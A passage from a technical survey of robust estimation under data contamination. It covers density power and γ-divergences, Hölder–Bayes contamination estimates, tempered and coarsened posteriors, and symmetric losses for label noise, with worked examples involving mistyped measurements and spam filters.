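*A comparison of related density-based minimum divergence estimators* (Jones, Hjort and colleagues, 2000) compared the density power estimator with a competitor of this normalised kind, equivalent to a method Windham proposed in 1995, and found that the two perform quite similarly overall. They differ in the limit of extreme values. *A Unified Representation of Density-Power-Based Divergences Reducible to M-Estimation* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows that within a broad family containing both divergences, only the γ-divergence is redescending in general. The density power estimate of a normal mean is redescending, but the estimate of the spread is not, because the estimating equation still includes a full share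 of the correction for an infinitely distant example.

Kanamori and Hironori Fujisawa's Hölder divergences, from 2013, contain both methods. Let S be the sample average of f(xᵢ)^γ, and let C = ∫ f^(1+γ) be the average one would expect if all the data came from the model. A Hölder method minimises

φ(S/C) · C

for a chosen function φ with φ(1) = −1 and φ(z) ≥ −z^(1+γ), conditions that keep the divergence from going below zero. The choice φ(z) = γ − (1+γ)z gives the density power divergence, up to a constant factor. The choice φ(z) = −z^(1+γ) gives −S^(1+γ)/C^γ, which has the same minimiser as the γ-divergence.

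### Tail overlap

These methods easily handle the example of five good measurements around 10 and a mistyped 50. With a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.5, the 50 has a weight of exp(−400), and the estimate is 10.0. If the mistyped value were 11 instead, its weight would be 0.83 and the estimate would be 10.15. The plain mean would be 10.17, so the weighting would remove about an eighth of the error.

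The weight of the 11 depends on the assumed spread. If the standard deviation is estimated from the median absolute residual, it is about 0.22. The 11 is then more than four standard deviations from the centre, so its weight falls to 0.006 and the estimate returns to 10.0.

Tail overlap puts a number on this. If Q is the distribution of the bad examples, the overlap is ρ(θ) = ∫ f^γ dQ, the average over the bad examples of the same power of the density that serves as their weight. Under Huber's contamination model, the sample average S splits into two parts:

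S ≈ (1 − ε) · (average of f^γ over good examples) + ε · ρ(θ)

If ρ is close to zero, the second part is negligible. The γ-divergence takes the logarithm, which turns the factor 1 − ε into a separate additive constant. This constant does not move the minimum, so the estimate is the same at 40% contamination as at 4%.

When the overlap is not zero, its size affects the error far more than the contamination rate does. Suppose the good data are standard normal, the spread is known and β = 0.5. If 30% of the data sit at six standard deviations, the estimated mean is off by 0.0006. If only 5% sit at two standard deviations, it is off by 0.074, more than a hundred times as much. The plain mean would be off by 1.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

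Fujisawa and colleagues prove in general that the squared distance between the fitted and true parameters is at most a constant times ε · ρ, where ε is the contaminated fraction of the data and ρ is the overlap. The bound is proportional to both factors, but ρ can vary far more than ε. Raising contamination from 4% to 40% multiplies ε by ten, while moving the bad data from two to six standard deviations away divides ρ by about 3,000.

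However, the bound assumes that the model is right for the good data and that the objective curves upwards throughout a region containing both the fitted and the true parameters. It also depends on the overlap at the fitted parameters. If the fit has settled on a cluster of bad examples, it gives them high density, so the overlap is large and the bound guarantees little.

### Estimating how much of the data is bad

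The quantities S and C also give an estimate of the contamination rate. Hölder–Bayes, the method of Fujisawa and colleagues, replaces the model f with (1 − ε)f, a curve whose total mass is only the good share of the data, and fits ε along with θ. No model of the bad examples is necessary. Under the density power choice of φ, the quantity to minimise becomes

γ(1−ε)^(1+γ) C − (1+γ)(1−ε)^γ S

Its derivative with respect to ε is γ(1+γ)(1−ε)^(γ−1) · [S − (1−ε)C], which is zero at

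ε̂ = 1 − S/C

If the bad examples have almost no density under the model, they add nothing to S, so S/C is the share of good examples.

Substituting ε̂ into the objective gives −S^(1+γ)/C^γ, which is the γ-divergence version again. Letting ε vary therefore also corrects the inflated spread of the density power estimate. The γ-divergence cannot be used to estimate ε, because the factors of 1 − ε cancel.

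Overlap makes the count too low. With unlimited data and the correct θ, the estimate is

ε̂ = ε(1 − ρ/C)

For a normal model with γ = 0.5 and 20% of the data bad, the estimated share of bad data is 19.6% if the bad values are four standard deviations from the mean, 11% if they are two away, and 0.9% if they are one away. The estimate would be negative if they were at the mean. The method therefore fails to count the same errors that it fails to down-weight when fitting the model.

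Hölder–Bayes builds a generalised posterior by using this objective in place of the negative log-likelihood. Each draw from the posterior contains a θ and an ε, and the method flags the nε examples with the lowest density under that θ. An example's suspicion score is the share of draws in which it is flagged. Hölder-DPO, an earlier method, uses a Hölder divergence to estimate the contamination rate in human judgments of language models' answers.

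In simulated regressions with 1,000 examples, Fujisawa and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the examples by adding about six noise standard deviations to their responses. At 40%, the estimate of ε, the corrupted fraction, averaged 0.399 over 30 datasets. The prediction error on clean data stayed near the noise level of 1, as it did with the γ-divergence. The error was 2.60 for a standard Bayesian fit and 2.32 for a heavy-tailed Student-t model. In one dataset with a nominal 200 corrupted examples, the 95% interval for their number was 137 to 251.

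On uncontaminated data, the estimated contamination averaged 3.5% in regression and 6.1% in a second experiment on a two-dimensional mean and spread. Both averages are higher than the 3.3% average label error rate that Northcutt and colleagues found in their ten datasets, so at these sample sizes an estimate of a few per cent is weak evidence of any contamination.

They also corrupted 20% of the responses in three real datasets, again by about six standard deviations, and fitted linear models. In two of the datasets, the estimated corruption rates were 20.6% and 20.9%, and prediction errors fell by 40% or more compared with standard Bayes. On Californian house prices, the average error fell from 1.57 to 0.97 but varied widely between splits of the data. The estimated rate there was 24%, and about one in six of the records that the method removed had an uncorrupted price. A linear model describes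 house prices only roughly, and the estimate includes any records that the model fits poorly. All the errors introduced in these experiments are large, so the results confirm the theory where corrupted and clean data overlap little, but do not test the harder case where they overlap more.

### When the outlier rate depends on the input

In regression and classification, the contamination rate can differ from one input to another, as it does when users misreport newsletters more often than other mail. Write ε(x) for the rate at input x, S(x) for the average of f(y | x)^γ over the outcomes recorded there, and C(x) for ∫ f(y | x)^(1+γ) dy. Kawashima and Fujisawa compare two ways to extend the γ-divergence to this setting:

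| Version | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Normalise at each input | average over x of S(x) / C(x)^(γ/(1+γ)) |
| Normalise once | (average of S(x)) / (average of C(x))^(γ/(1+γ)) |

Suppose the bad outcomes lie far out in the tails at every input. Then S(x) is multiplied by 1 − ε(x). If the method normalises at each input, this factor multiplies everything that input contributes. The true parameters maximise each contribution separately, so they also maximise the reweighted average. If the method normalises only once, the factor reduces each input's contribution to the numerator but not to the denominator. The reduction is largest for heavily contaminated inputs, so the estimate can move away from the true parameters.

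The two versions give the same estimate when C(x) is the same for every input, as in ordinary regression with constant noise. The single normalisation is also safe when ε(x) is constant. A spam filter meets neither condition. Its C(x) is p^(1+γ) + (1−p)^(1+γ), where p is the spam probability, which varies from message to message. Hung and colleagues' 2017 robustness result for mislabelled logistic regression required a sufficiently large γ, but Kawashima and Fujisawa's later result for normalising at each input does not.

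Their condition on the tails is harder to meet with labels than with numbers, because a wrong label is not always improbable under the model. With γ = 0.5, a wrong label has an overlap of 0.1 when the correct model classifies the message with 99% confidence, and 0.55 when its confidence is 70%.

Even when the correct labels are clear, these divergences protect a classifier only if it is too rigid to reproduce the errors. They are all zero only when the model matches the distribution of the data, which includes the errors. For obvious spam with a spam probability of 0.99, one wrong label cancels 99 correct ones under cross-entropy. The density power weight with β = 0.5 alone would reduce this to about 10, but the correction restores it to exactly 99. Correct and wrong labels each push the model about a ninth as hard as under cross-entropy, so a wrong label on such a message has less effect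 on word weights that other messages share. But a model that can fit this kind of message separately still reproduces the recorded label frequencies. If users report 60% of newsletters as spam, such a model gives newsletters a spam probability of 0.6, including under either version of the γ-divergence.

### Regression networks

Neural networks are a demanding application because they are flexible. In *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences*, Ghosh and Jana (2026) minimise the density power loss to train networks that predict a number, and call the method rRNet. With normal noise of standard deviation σ, an example with residual e has the weight exp(−βe²/2σ²). Training alternates between running a standard gradient method on the network for 100 passes through the data with σ fixed and finding the best σ for the new residuals. The first σ comes from the median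 absolute deviation of the untrained network's residuals.

Ghosh and Jana prove three kinds of result, all for noise whose log-density is strictly concave, such as normal noise:

- **Convergence.** If each network update lowers the loss by enough, the loss never rises, and any point at which the parameters settle is stationary. A stationary point need not be the global minimum.
- **Bounded influence.** For every β > 0, a vanishingly small share of bad responses at a given input has a bounded effect on the fit, provided the model is otherwise correct. A bound that holds across all inputs also requires the network's gradients to stay bounded from one input to the next, so the problem of extreme inputs returns here as an assumption.
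- **Breakdown point.** For β between 0 and 1, the breakdown point is 50%, against zero for least squares. The model must again be correct for the good data, and the bad responses must move out of every bounded range.

The last condition drives the tail overlap to zero, so the breakdown theorem covers the kind of contamination that density-power weights handle best. The theorem also describes the global minimum of the loss, which training may not reach.

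The 50% figure matches the breakdown point that *Asymptotic Breakdown Point Analysis for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators* (2023) gives for a location estimate with a fixed spread. This is expected when the bad responses are spread like the good ones, because fitting the larger group then gives the lower loss. A tight cluster of bad responses appears to be an exception, because the method can reduce σ and a narrower fit has a higher density.

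In one example, β is 0.5, the noise has standard deviation 1, and 40% of the responses lie in a distant cluster with standard deviation 0.05. Many copies of one wrong value would form such a cluster. Ignoring constants shared by both fits, a network that fits the majority can reach an average loss of −0.67, but one that predicts the cluster's value everywhere can reach a lower loss, −1.00, however distant the cluster is. This cluster satisfies the theorem's conditions if σ may fall to about 0.09, so the guarantee seems to need a limit on how concentrated the bad responses can be.

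Ghosh and Jana simulated 1,000 datasets of 100 to 800 examples from each of seven functions and corrupted 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the examples. The networks had between 16 and 10,351 parameters. Their comparison included least squares and six robust alternatives, including absolute error, Huber's loss, the biweight and trimmed squares. They report that rRNet gave more stable predictions than the existing robust methods in most of the settings they studied, which also included real datasets.

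Most of the planted errors were again much larger than the ordinary noise. For four of the functions, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 and the planted errors averaged 2, or twenty standard deviations. The function of seven variables was a harder test, with noise of standard deviation 1 and planted errors with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. About a fifth of those errors fall within two noise standard deviations of zero, so their size does not distinguish them from ordinary noise.

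## Tempering the likelihood

Density-power weights give each example its own weight. Tempering is a simpler adjustment from Bayesian statistics, and it discounts all the data equally. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior π(θ), a distribution that describes what the analyst believes about the parameters before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood gives the posterior, which describes the updated belief. Tempering puts an exponent ζ on the likelihood:

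π_ζ(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ π(θ) · ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | θ)^ζ

The tempered posterior, or power posterior, is formed by raising the likelihood to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and an exponent of 0 gives the prior. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, attribute the method's popularity largely to its robustness, but that robustness doesn't extend to outliers.

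### What a single exponent leaves unchanged

At the peak of the tempered posterior, the derivative of its logarithm is zero. If uᵢ is the derivative of log p(xᵢ | θ), the ordinary push of example i, then

ζ Σ uᵢ + (log π)′ = 0

The exponent ζ multiplies every example's log-likelihood gradient uᵢ by the same factor, so an outlier has the same influence relative to the other examples as before. Dividing the condition for the posterior peak by ζ gives Σ uᵢ + (1/ζ)(log π)′ = 0, which is the condition for the full likelihood with a stronger prior, π^(1/ζ). If the prior is flat, its derivative is zero and the peak is the maximum-likelihood estimate for every ζ. The exponent also multiplies the curvature of the log-likelihood, so with a weak prior the posterior variance grows by a factor of about 1/ζ.

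Suppose six measurements are recorded as 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 50, where the 50 is a typo. The measurements have a known variance of 1, and their mean has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 100. The measurements sum to 100, so raising the likelihood to the power ζ gives a posterior with mean 100ζ/(6ζ + 0.01) and variance 1/(6ζ + 0.01).

| Exponent ζ | Mean, all six values | Variance, all six values | Mean, five good values only |
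|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.64 | 0.17 | 9.98 |
| 0.1 | 16.39 | 1.64 | 9.80 |
| 0.01 | 14.29 | 14.3 | 8.33 |
| 0.001 | 6.25 | 62.5 | 3.33 |

An exponent of 0.1 moves the mean by a quarter of a unit and increases the variance about tenfold. The 95% interval, from 13.9 to 18.9, still excludes 10, and includes it only once the exponent falls to about 0.02. The mean reaches 10 at an exponent of 0.0025, but only because the prior happens to pull it in the opposite direction from the error. If the typist had entered −30 instead of 50, the ordinary estimate would be 3.3 and tempering would move it further from 10.

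The same holds for a spam filter. Tempering multiplies every cross-entropy gradient by ζ, so when the filter assigns obvious spam a spam probability of 0.99, the gradient from one wrong label still cancels the gradients from 99 correct ones.

### Coarsening

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, derived an exponent from an explicit assumption about the errors. They suppose that the model generated an unobserved ideal dataset and that the recorded data are a slightly distorted copy of it. The ordinary posterior assumes that the two are identical, whereas the coarsened posterior assumes only that the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the recorded and the ideal frequencies is below some radius R. Since the analyst rarely knows R, Miller and Dunson give it an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, so the probability that R exceeds D is exp(−αD). The likelihood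 of θ is then the average of exp(−αD) over the ideal datasets that the model with parameters θ could generate.

For data with finitely many possible values, they approximate this average with two normal curves. The ideal frequencies vary around the model's probabilities with covariance C/n, for some matrix C. The factor exp(−αD) is close to a normal curve around the recorded frequencies with covariance C/α. Averaging one curve over the other adds the covariances, which gives C(1/n + 1/α) where the ordinary likelihood has C/n. This is the same as reducing the sample size from n to 1/(1/n + 1/α), so the exponent is

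ζ = α/(α + n)

Miller and Dunson describe the extension to continuous data as heuristic. The reduced sample size nζ never exceeds α, so a large dataset can't make the posterior arbitrarily certain. With α = 100, for example, a hundred examples count as 50 and ten thousand count as about 99.

Their simplest example tests whether a coin is fair. An analyst who expects recording errors to shift the share of heads by about 0.02 sets α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but the errors produce 51% heads. With even prior odds and 100,000 tosses, their formulas give a fair coin a probability below one in a million under the ordinary posterior and 96% under the coarsened posterior. If the share of heads is 56%, well outside the tolerance, the coarsened probability of a fair coin falls to 0.4%.

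Coarsening is most useful for choosing between models of different complexity. The evidence against a simple model that fits slightly badly grows in proportion to n, but the built-in penalty on a complex model grows only with log n. With enough data, the complex model is preferred even if the misfit is trivial. Miller and Dunson showed this using data from two equally large groups, each with a skewed distribution. They fitted a mixture of up to ten normal curves to samples of 20 to 10,000 points. As the sample grew, the ordinary posterior used more and more curves to reproduce the skewness, while the coarsened posterior with α = 100 continued to favour two. The coarsened fit matched the data less closely but showed the two groups clearly.

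The errors in these examples are small and spread over much of the data. In regression with noise of standard deviation σ, distortions that shift the mean by about δ correspond to α = 2σ²/δ², so a shift of a fifth of the noise level gives α = 50. A gross outlier is a large distortion by the same measure, because its log probability is so low. If the true model is a normal curve around 10 with variance 1, and a sixth of the data lie around 50, the divergence is about 133. An analyst who expected that much distortion would have to set α to 1/133, and the six measurements together would then count for less than a hundredth of one observation.

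Coarsening also loses precision when the data are cleaner than expected. In a simulated regression, Miller and Dunson's posterior was considerably wider than necessary for one coefficient. They left open how to infer α from the data.

### Choosing the exponent from the data

Peter Grünwald's SafeBayes method selects the exponent by testing predictions. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models, and a Proposal for Repairing It* (2017), he and Thijs van Ommen studied a regression in which about half of the points lay exactly at the origin and the rest had ordinary noise, although the model assumed the same noise everywhere. The ordinary posterior favoured models that were far too complex and predicted badly. SafeBayes selected a lower exponent, which largely fixed the problem.

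The procedure goes through the data in order:

1. Choose a candidate exponent ζ.
2. Form the tempered posterior from the first i − 1 examples.
3. Average −log p(xᵢ | θ) over draws of θ from that posterior.
4. Add up these averages over all i, and repeat for the other candidates.
5. Keep the exponent with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the losses of individual draws. Ordinary Bayesian prediction averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm. A mixture of many bad models can score well on that measure, because their errors may offset one another. SafeBayes scores each draw separately, so it penalises a posterior whose draws disagree.

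For a normal mean with variance 1, the average in step 3 is half the squared error of the posterior mean plus half the posterior variance, plus a constant. A lower exponent increases the variance, so SafeBayes can select it only if shrinking the estimate towards the prior improves the predictions. In the six-number example, the result depends on the order of the data. If the 50 comes last, SafeBayes keeps an exponent of 1 and the estimate stays at 16.64. If the 50 comes first, it selects an exponent of about 0.003 and the estimate is about 11, again because the prior happens to shift the estimate in the right direction.

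Ray and colleagues compared SafeBayes with four other ways of choosing the exponent. They simulated up to 5,000 examples from a regression with three inputs and fitted a model that omitted one. The omitted input acts as extra noise, raising the true variance around the fitted line from 1 to 2, while the model still assumes 1. Tempering suits this error well because an exponent of one half would give the posterior the correct width.

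SafeBayes and ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation gave exponents that settled near a constant as the sample size n grew. Bayesian cross-validation, which maximises the probability of held-out examples after averaging over the posterior, gave exponents that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n. This is probably because the model's noise level is fixed too low, so only a wide posterior can widen its predictions. When the model was correct, Bayesian cross-validation gave an effectively infinite exponent in about half of the large datasets, which collapses the posterior to the maximum-likelihood estimate. Splitting the data into training and test sets gave the same mixed result whether or not the model was correct.

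Ray and colleagues then worked out how the tempered posterior behaves in large samples when the exponent depends on the data. If the exponent ζ shrinks more slowly than 1/n, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, with variance proportional to 1/(ζn). If ζ shrinks as fast as 1/n, the total weight of the data stays bounded and the effect of the prior never disappears. Coarsening is designed to have this effect, since its exponent α/(α + n) is close to α/n for large n.

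The posterior mean needs a larger exponent than the posterior as a whole. The prior shifts the mean by about 1/(ζn), and random sampling error is about 1/√n, so the shift is negligible only if ζ shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, the threshold that Ray and colleagues prove. Tuning the exponent does not remove the effect of outliers in any of these cases, because the normal distribution is centred on an estimate that the outliers have already moved.

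### A separate exponent for each example

Wang, Kucukelbir and Blei (2017), in *Robust Probabilistic Modeling with Bayesian Data Reweighting*, gave each example its own exponent wᵢ and inferred the exponents together with the parameters:

π(θ) · ∏ᵢ π(wᵢ) · p(xᵢ | θ)^wᵢ

The exponents need a prior. Any label with a probability below 1 fits better with a smaller exponent, so without a prior every exponent would be zero at the best fit and the data would have no effect.

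For example, the exponent w can have the prior density e^(−w), which has mean 1. Averaging p^w over this prior gives 1/(1 − log p), so the loss for an example becomes log(1 − log p) instead of −log p. This multiplies the example's usual gradient by 1/(1 − log p), a factor that, unlike a common exponent, is smaller for examples that fit badly. In the six-number example, the 50 gets a weight of about 1/800, and the estimate near the good values is 10.02.

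For labels the reduction is milder, because the weight depends on the logarithm of the probability. A label with probability 0.01 keeps a weight of 0.18, compared with 0.1 under density-power weighting with β = 0.5. For obvious spam, to which the model gives a spam probability of 0.99, one wrong label cancels about 18 correct ones, compared with 99 without weighting. However, this loss has no correction term like the one in the density power divergence, so if 90% of the labels for some kind of message are "spam", a flexible model that minimises the loss gives those messages a spam probability of 0.98.

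### Replacing the likelihood with a robust loss

Both changes fit into the framework of generalised posteriors. Matsubara, Knoblauch and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Generalised Bayesian Inference for Intractable Likelihoods*, write a generalised posterior as

π(θ) · exp(−λ n L(θ))

up to a constant, where L is an average loss over the data and λ > 0 sets how much the data count relative to the prior. If L is the average of −log p, this is the tempered posterior with ζ = λ. Changing λ alone mainly affects the width, while a different L can change how much each example counts, as it does in Hölder–Bayes.

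With the density power loss, β = 0.5 and λ = 1, the generalised posterior for the six numbers peaks at 9.97. About 5% of its probability remains spread out like the prior, because the loss is bounded and six examples are too few to rule out entirely values of θ far from the data. That share would shrink with more data.

The posterior influence function is Hampel's derivative applied to the posterior density at θ instead of to an estimate. If Pₙ is the distribution of the sample and Δ_y puts all its mass at y, it is

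PIF(y, θ) = d/dε π(θ; (1 − ε)Pₙ + εΔ_y) at ε = 0

Matsubara and colleagues call a posterior globally bias-robust if this derivative is bounded over all y and θ.

For a normal mean with variance 1, differentiating the tempered posterior gives

PIF(y, θ) = ζn · π_ζ(θ | data) · (y − x̄)(θ − m)

where x̄ is the sample mean and m is the posterior mean. This grows without limit as y moves away, for any positive ζ. Multiplying by θ and integrating gives the effect on the posterior mean, which is ζn(y − x̄) times the posterior variance. With a flat prior that variance is 1/(ζn), so the exponent cancels and the effect is y − x̄, the same as the influence function of the ordinary mean. Under the density power loss with a known spread, y enters only through the bounded quantity f(y)^β, and the posterior influence function is bounded.

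### Direct comparisons with contaminated data

Matsubara and colleagues compared these approaches on 100 values drawn around a true mean of 1, with up to 20% of them replaced by values around 10. In other runs, they replaced 10% of the values and moved the replacements as far out as 20. They set the tempering exponent using Holmes and Walker's rule, which compares the information the observations should provide under the fitted model with the information they actually provide.

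The tempered posterior moved towards the bad values. Putting typical data with 10% contamination at 10 into their formulas gives an exponent of 0.66 and a posterior mean of 1.87, compared with 1.88 without tempering. The tempered mean is about seven posterior standard deviations from the true value. With the bad values at 20, the exponent falls to 0.49, but the mean is 2.84, compared with 2.87 without tempering.

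Two generalised posteriors stayed close to 1. One used the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares smoothed versions of the data and the model. The other used a kernel Stein discrepancy, which compares the data with the slope of the model's log-density, and a weight of 1/√(1 + x²) to limit the effect of large values. That weight is centred at 0, close to the true mean. When the weight was centred at 5 instead, the posterior lost robustness and precision.

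The unweighted Stein discrepancy did little better than tempering. In a second experiment, with a five-variable model, it was more sensitive to contamination than the ordinary posterior. Robustness therefore requires a loss that limits the effect of extreme values, not just a divergence in place of the likelihood. The weighted version stayed near the true parameters in that experiment, but on clean data its posterior was almost twice as wide as the ordinary one.

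In *Adaptation of the Tuning Parameter in General Bayesian Inference with Robust Divergence*, Yonekura and Sugasawa (2022) studied how to choose the power in a generalised posterior based on the density power divergence. They drew 100 values around 1 and added 5 to some of them. Bayesian analysts often compare models by their evidence, the average likelihood over the prior, but here the evidence rose steadily with the power up to the largest value tried. The exponential of the density power loss is not a probability density for the data, so its average over the prior doesn't measure how well a given power predicts the data.

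They replaced the evidence with the Hyvärinen score, which uses only derivatives with respect to the data and so doesn't require the density to integrate to one. Using this score to choose the power gave 0.19 when 10% of the values were bad and 0.33 when 30% were. With unlimited data, those powers would put the estimate at about 1.08 and 1.11, whereas any fixed tempering exponent would leave it at 1.5 and 2.5.

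*Robust Bayes-like Estimation* (Baraud and Birgé, 2020) limits the influence of each example differently. Its ρ-posterior compares each candidate θ with every alternative θ′, replacing the logarithm of the likelihood ratio p(x | θ′)/p(x | θ) with a bounded function, such as (r − 1)/(r + 1), where r is the square root of the ratio. The values of this function are summed over the examples for each θ′, and the largest sum is the score of θ. A high score lowers the posterior probability of θ.

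In the six-number example, the ordinary log-likelihood is higher at 16.67 than at 10 by 133, because the 50 contributes 244 in favour of 16.67 and the good values contribute only 111 against it. Under the bounded comparison, each value contributes at most 1, so 10 is favoured by five to one. Baraud and Birgé prove that the ρ-posterior still concentrates near the truth when the model is slightly wrong, as measured by Hellinger distance, a bounded distance between distributions. When the model is correct, the ρ-posterior approaches the ordinary posterior under suitable conditions, so in large samples it avoids the loss of efficiency that comes with a fixed density power. Its main drawback is that it is hard to compute, because evaluating each candidate θ requires a search over all its rivals.

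### When exponents above one predict better

Bayesian neural networks average predictions over a posterior on the network's weights. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that these networks often predict better when the likelihood is raised to a power above one, which makes the posterior narrower. Their version of this "cold posterior effect" raises the prior to the same power. The result is surprising if a power below one is a remedy for wrong models, since a network's model of its data is surely wrong in some respects.

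Aitchison (2021), in *A Statistical Theory of Cold Posteriors in Deep Neural Networks*, attributed the cold posterior effect to how people build image datasets. Suppose three annotators label each image independently, and curators keep only the images on which all three agree. If each annotator chooses label y with probability p, all three choose it with probability p³. The recorded label then represents three agreeing judgments, so the likelihood should be raised to the power of 3. This fits CIFAR-10, whose official test labels almost always match the most common human vote in Guo's count.

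Curation may not be the whole explanation. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) sampled network posteriors much more thoroughly and found little evidence of the effect. They attributed it largely to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of each image.

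## Loss functions that tolerate random label flips

Density-power weights and per-example exponents make an improbable label count for less. Some classification losses have a stronger property when labels are flipped at random: the best classifier on the noisy data is the same as on the clean data, even if many labels are wrong and nobody knows which.

### The symmetric-loss theorem

Let K be the number of classes and η the probability that a label is wrong, which for label noise is the contamination rate ε. Write ℓ(f(x), k) for the loss of a classifier f on input x when the label is k. The loss is symmetric if its values over all K labels add up to the same constant C for every prediction:

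Σₖ ℓ(f(x), k) = C

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that such a loss tolerates uniform label noise. An example with true label y keeps it with probability 1 − η and receives each other label with probability η/(K − 1), so its expected loss is

(1 − η) ℓ(f(x), y) + (η/(K − 1)) · (sum of ℓ(f(x), k) over the wrong labels k)

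By symmetry, the sum over the wrong labels is C − ℓ(f(x), y). Write R(f) for the average loss on clean data and R_η(f) for the average on noisy data. Substituting and averaging over all examples gives

R_η(f) = (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f) + Cη/(K − 1)

The last term is the same for every classifier. If η is below (K − 1)/K, the coefficient of R(f) is positive, so the noisy loss ranks all classifiers in the same order as the clean loss and has the same minimiser. The proof makes no assumption about the data or the model class.

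With ten classes and 40% wrong labels, the factor multiplying the clean loss is 1 − 0.4 × 10/9 = 0.556. A difference of 0.3 between two classifiers' clean losses therefore shrinks to 0.167 but keeps its sign. The limit for ten classes is 90% wrong labels, where every label is equally likely whatever the true class, and the limit for two classes is 50%.

*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same noise as replacing a share of the labels with random draws from all K classes, including the correct one, which makes the result easier to see. With ten classes, getting 40% wrong labels means replacing 44.4% of them and leaving the other 55.6% clean. A random label has an expected loss of C/K under every prediction, so the examples with replaced labels favour no classifier over any other.

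### Absolute error and cross-entropy

Cross-entropy is not symmetric. If a filter gives a message a spam probability of 0.99, the losses for the two possible labels, 0.01 and 4.6, add up to about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5, they add up to only 1.39, so random labels pull predictions towards 0.5.

Absolute error sets the target to 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others, and adds up the absolute gaps between the target and the predicted probabilities. The recorded label contributes 1 − p_y and the other labels together contribute the same amount, so the loss is 2 − 2p_y. The losses for all K possible labels add up to 2K − 2 for every prediction, so absolute error is symmetric. With squared gaps, the sum is between K − 1 and 2K − 2, depending on the prediction, so the squared version is bounded but not symmetric.

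The gradient of absolute error lacks the factor 1/p that gives improbable labels so much influence under cross-entropy. Up to a constant, it is the density-power gradient with β = 1 without the correction term. When an obvious spam message has a spam probability of 0.99, a correct label and a wrong label each push the spam score by about 0.02, in opposite directions. One wrong label therefore cancels one correct label, instead of the 99 it would cancel under cross-entropy, so the more common label determines which way the score moves.

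As a result, absolute error is not a proper loss. If 60% of the labels for some kind of message are "spam", a flexible model that minimises this loss gives those messages a spam probability of 1. The classification may be right, but the probability does not measure how often such messages are spam.

Ghosh and colleagues trained networks on six datasets with artificially flipped labels. With 60% of the MNIST labels wrong, accuracy on clean test data was 98.0% under absolute error and 58.9% under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10, the same noise reduced accuracy from 78.1% to 53.3% under absolute error, while accuracy under cross-entropy fell to 30.8%. The CIFAR-10 drop under absolute error is consistent with the theorem, which describes the minimiser on unlimited data. At 60% noise, the differences in expected loss between classifiers shrink to a third of their clean size, so a finite sample distinguishes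 the classifiers less reliably.

### Noise that depends on the class or the input

Let T_ij again be the probability that an example of class i carries the label j. For class-dependent noise, Ghosh and colleagues need three conditions besides symmetry:

- Every loss value lies between 0 and C/(K − 1), which is 2 for absolute error.
- Some classifier in the model class has zero loss on the clean data.
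- Each class keeps its correct label more often than it receives any particular wrong one, so T_ii is larger than every T_ij.

Up to a constant, the expected noisy loss of an example of class y is minus the sum of (T_yy − T_yk) ℓ(f(x), k) over the wrong labels k. The third condition makes every coefficient T_yy − T_yk positive, so minimising this expected loss requires making the loss on each wrong label as large as possible. When the loss on each of the K − 1 wrong labels reaches the cap of C/(K − 1), these losses sum to C, so the loss on the true label is zero.

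The second condition is the hardest to meet. In the earlier archive, users leave 30% of spam filed as legitimate and report 1% of legitimate mail as spam. If 60% of the messages of some ambiguous kind are truly spam, only 0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 42.4% of them are labeled "spam", so a classifier trained to minimize absolute error classifies them all as legitimate. The same happens to every kind of message whose true spam share is between 50% and 71%.

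Ghosh and colleagues also let the error rate η(x) vary with the input, provided the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. (With two classes and an upper bound on η(x) below one half, theorists call this Massart noise.) The noise then weights each example's clean loss by 1 − η(x)K/(K − 1). Suppose all the weights are positive. If some classifier has zero clean loss, minimising the noisy loss also gives zero clean loss. Otherwise, the noisy minimiser's clean loss is at most the best clean loss divided by the smallest weight, or 1.8 times the best for ten classes with error rates up to 40%. Weights can also be negative. In a two-class spam filter, newsletters that users wrongly report as spam 60% of the time get a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2, so misclassifying them lowers the training loss.

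### Correcting the loss with known flip probabilities

Another approach works with almost any loss but requires the flip probabilities. For two classes, van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, give a formula from a 2013 paper by Natarajan and colleagues, which replaces the loss ℓ(y) with

[(1 − η) ℓ(y) − η ℓ(other label)] / (1 − 2η)

Averaging the corrected loss over the random flips cancels the terms for the other label and leaves the clean loss. If ℓ is symmetric, the formula only rescales and shifts it, so a symmetric loss works without knowing the flip rate η. Researchers have used the same kind of correction to handle errors in human preferences between two language model answers.

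*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to many classes and to class-dependent noise. Its backward correction multiplies the list of losses for all labels by the inverse of the matrix T. With the spam error rates above, a message labelled "spam" gets the loss 1.43 ℓ(spam) − 0.43 ℓ(legitimate). For any model class, the corrected loss averaged over the label noise equals the loss on the true label, but individual losses can be negative. With cross-entropy, the spam loss above falls without limit as the predicted spam probability approaches 1, so a network that can memorise individual messages can lower its training loss indefinitely.

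Their forward correction changes the predictions instead. If the model gives a message a spam probability of p, the probability that its recorded label is "spam" is 0.70p + 0.01(1 − p), and the loss compares this number with the recorded labels. About 70% of obvious spam is labeled "spam", which matches p = 1. Unlike absolute error, forward correction with a proper loss such as cross-entropy recovers the clean probabilities, provided the model is flexible enough to represent them.

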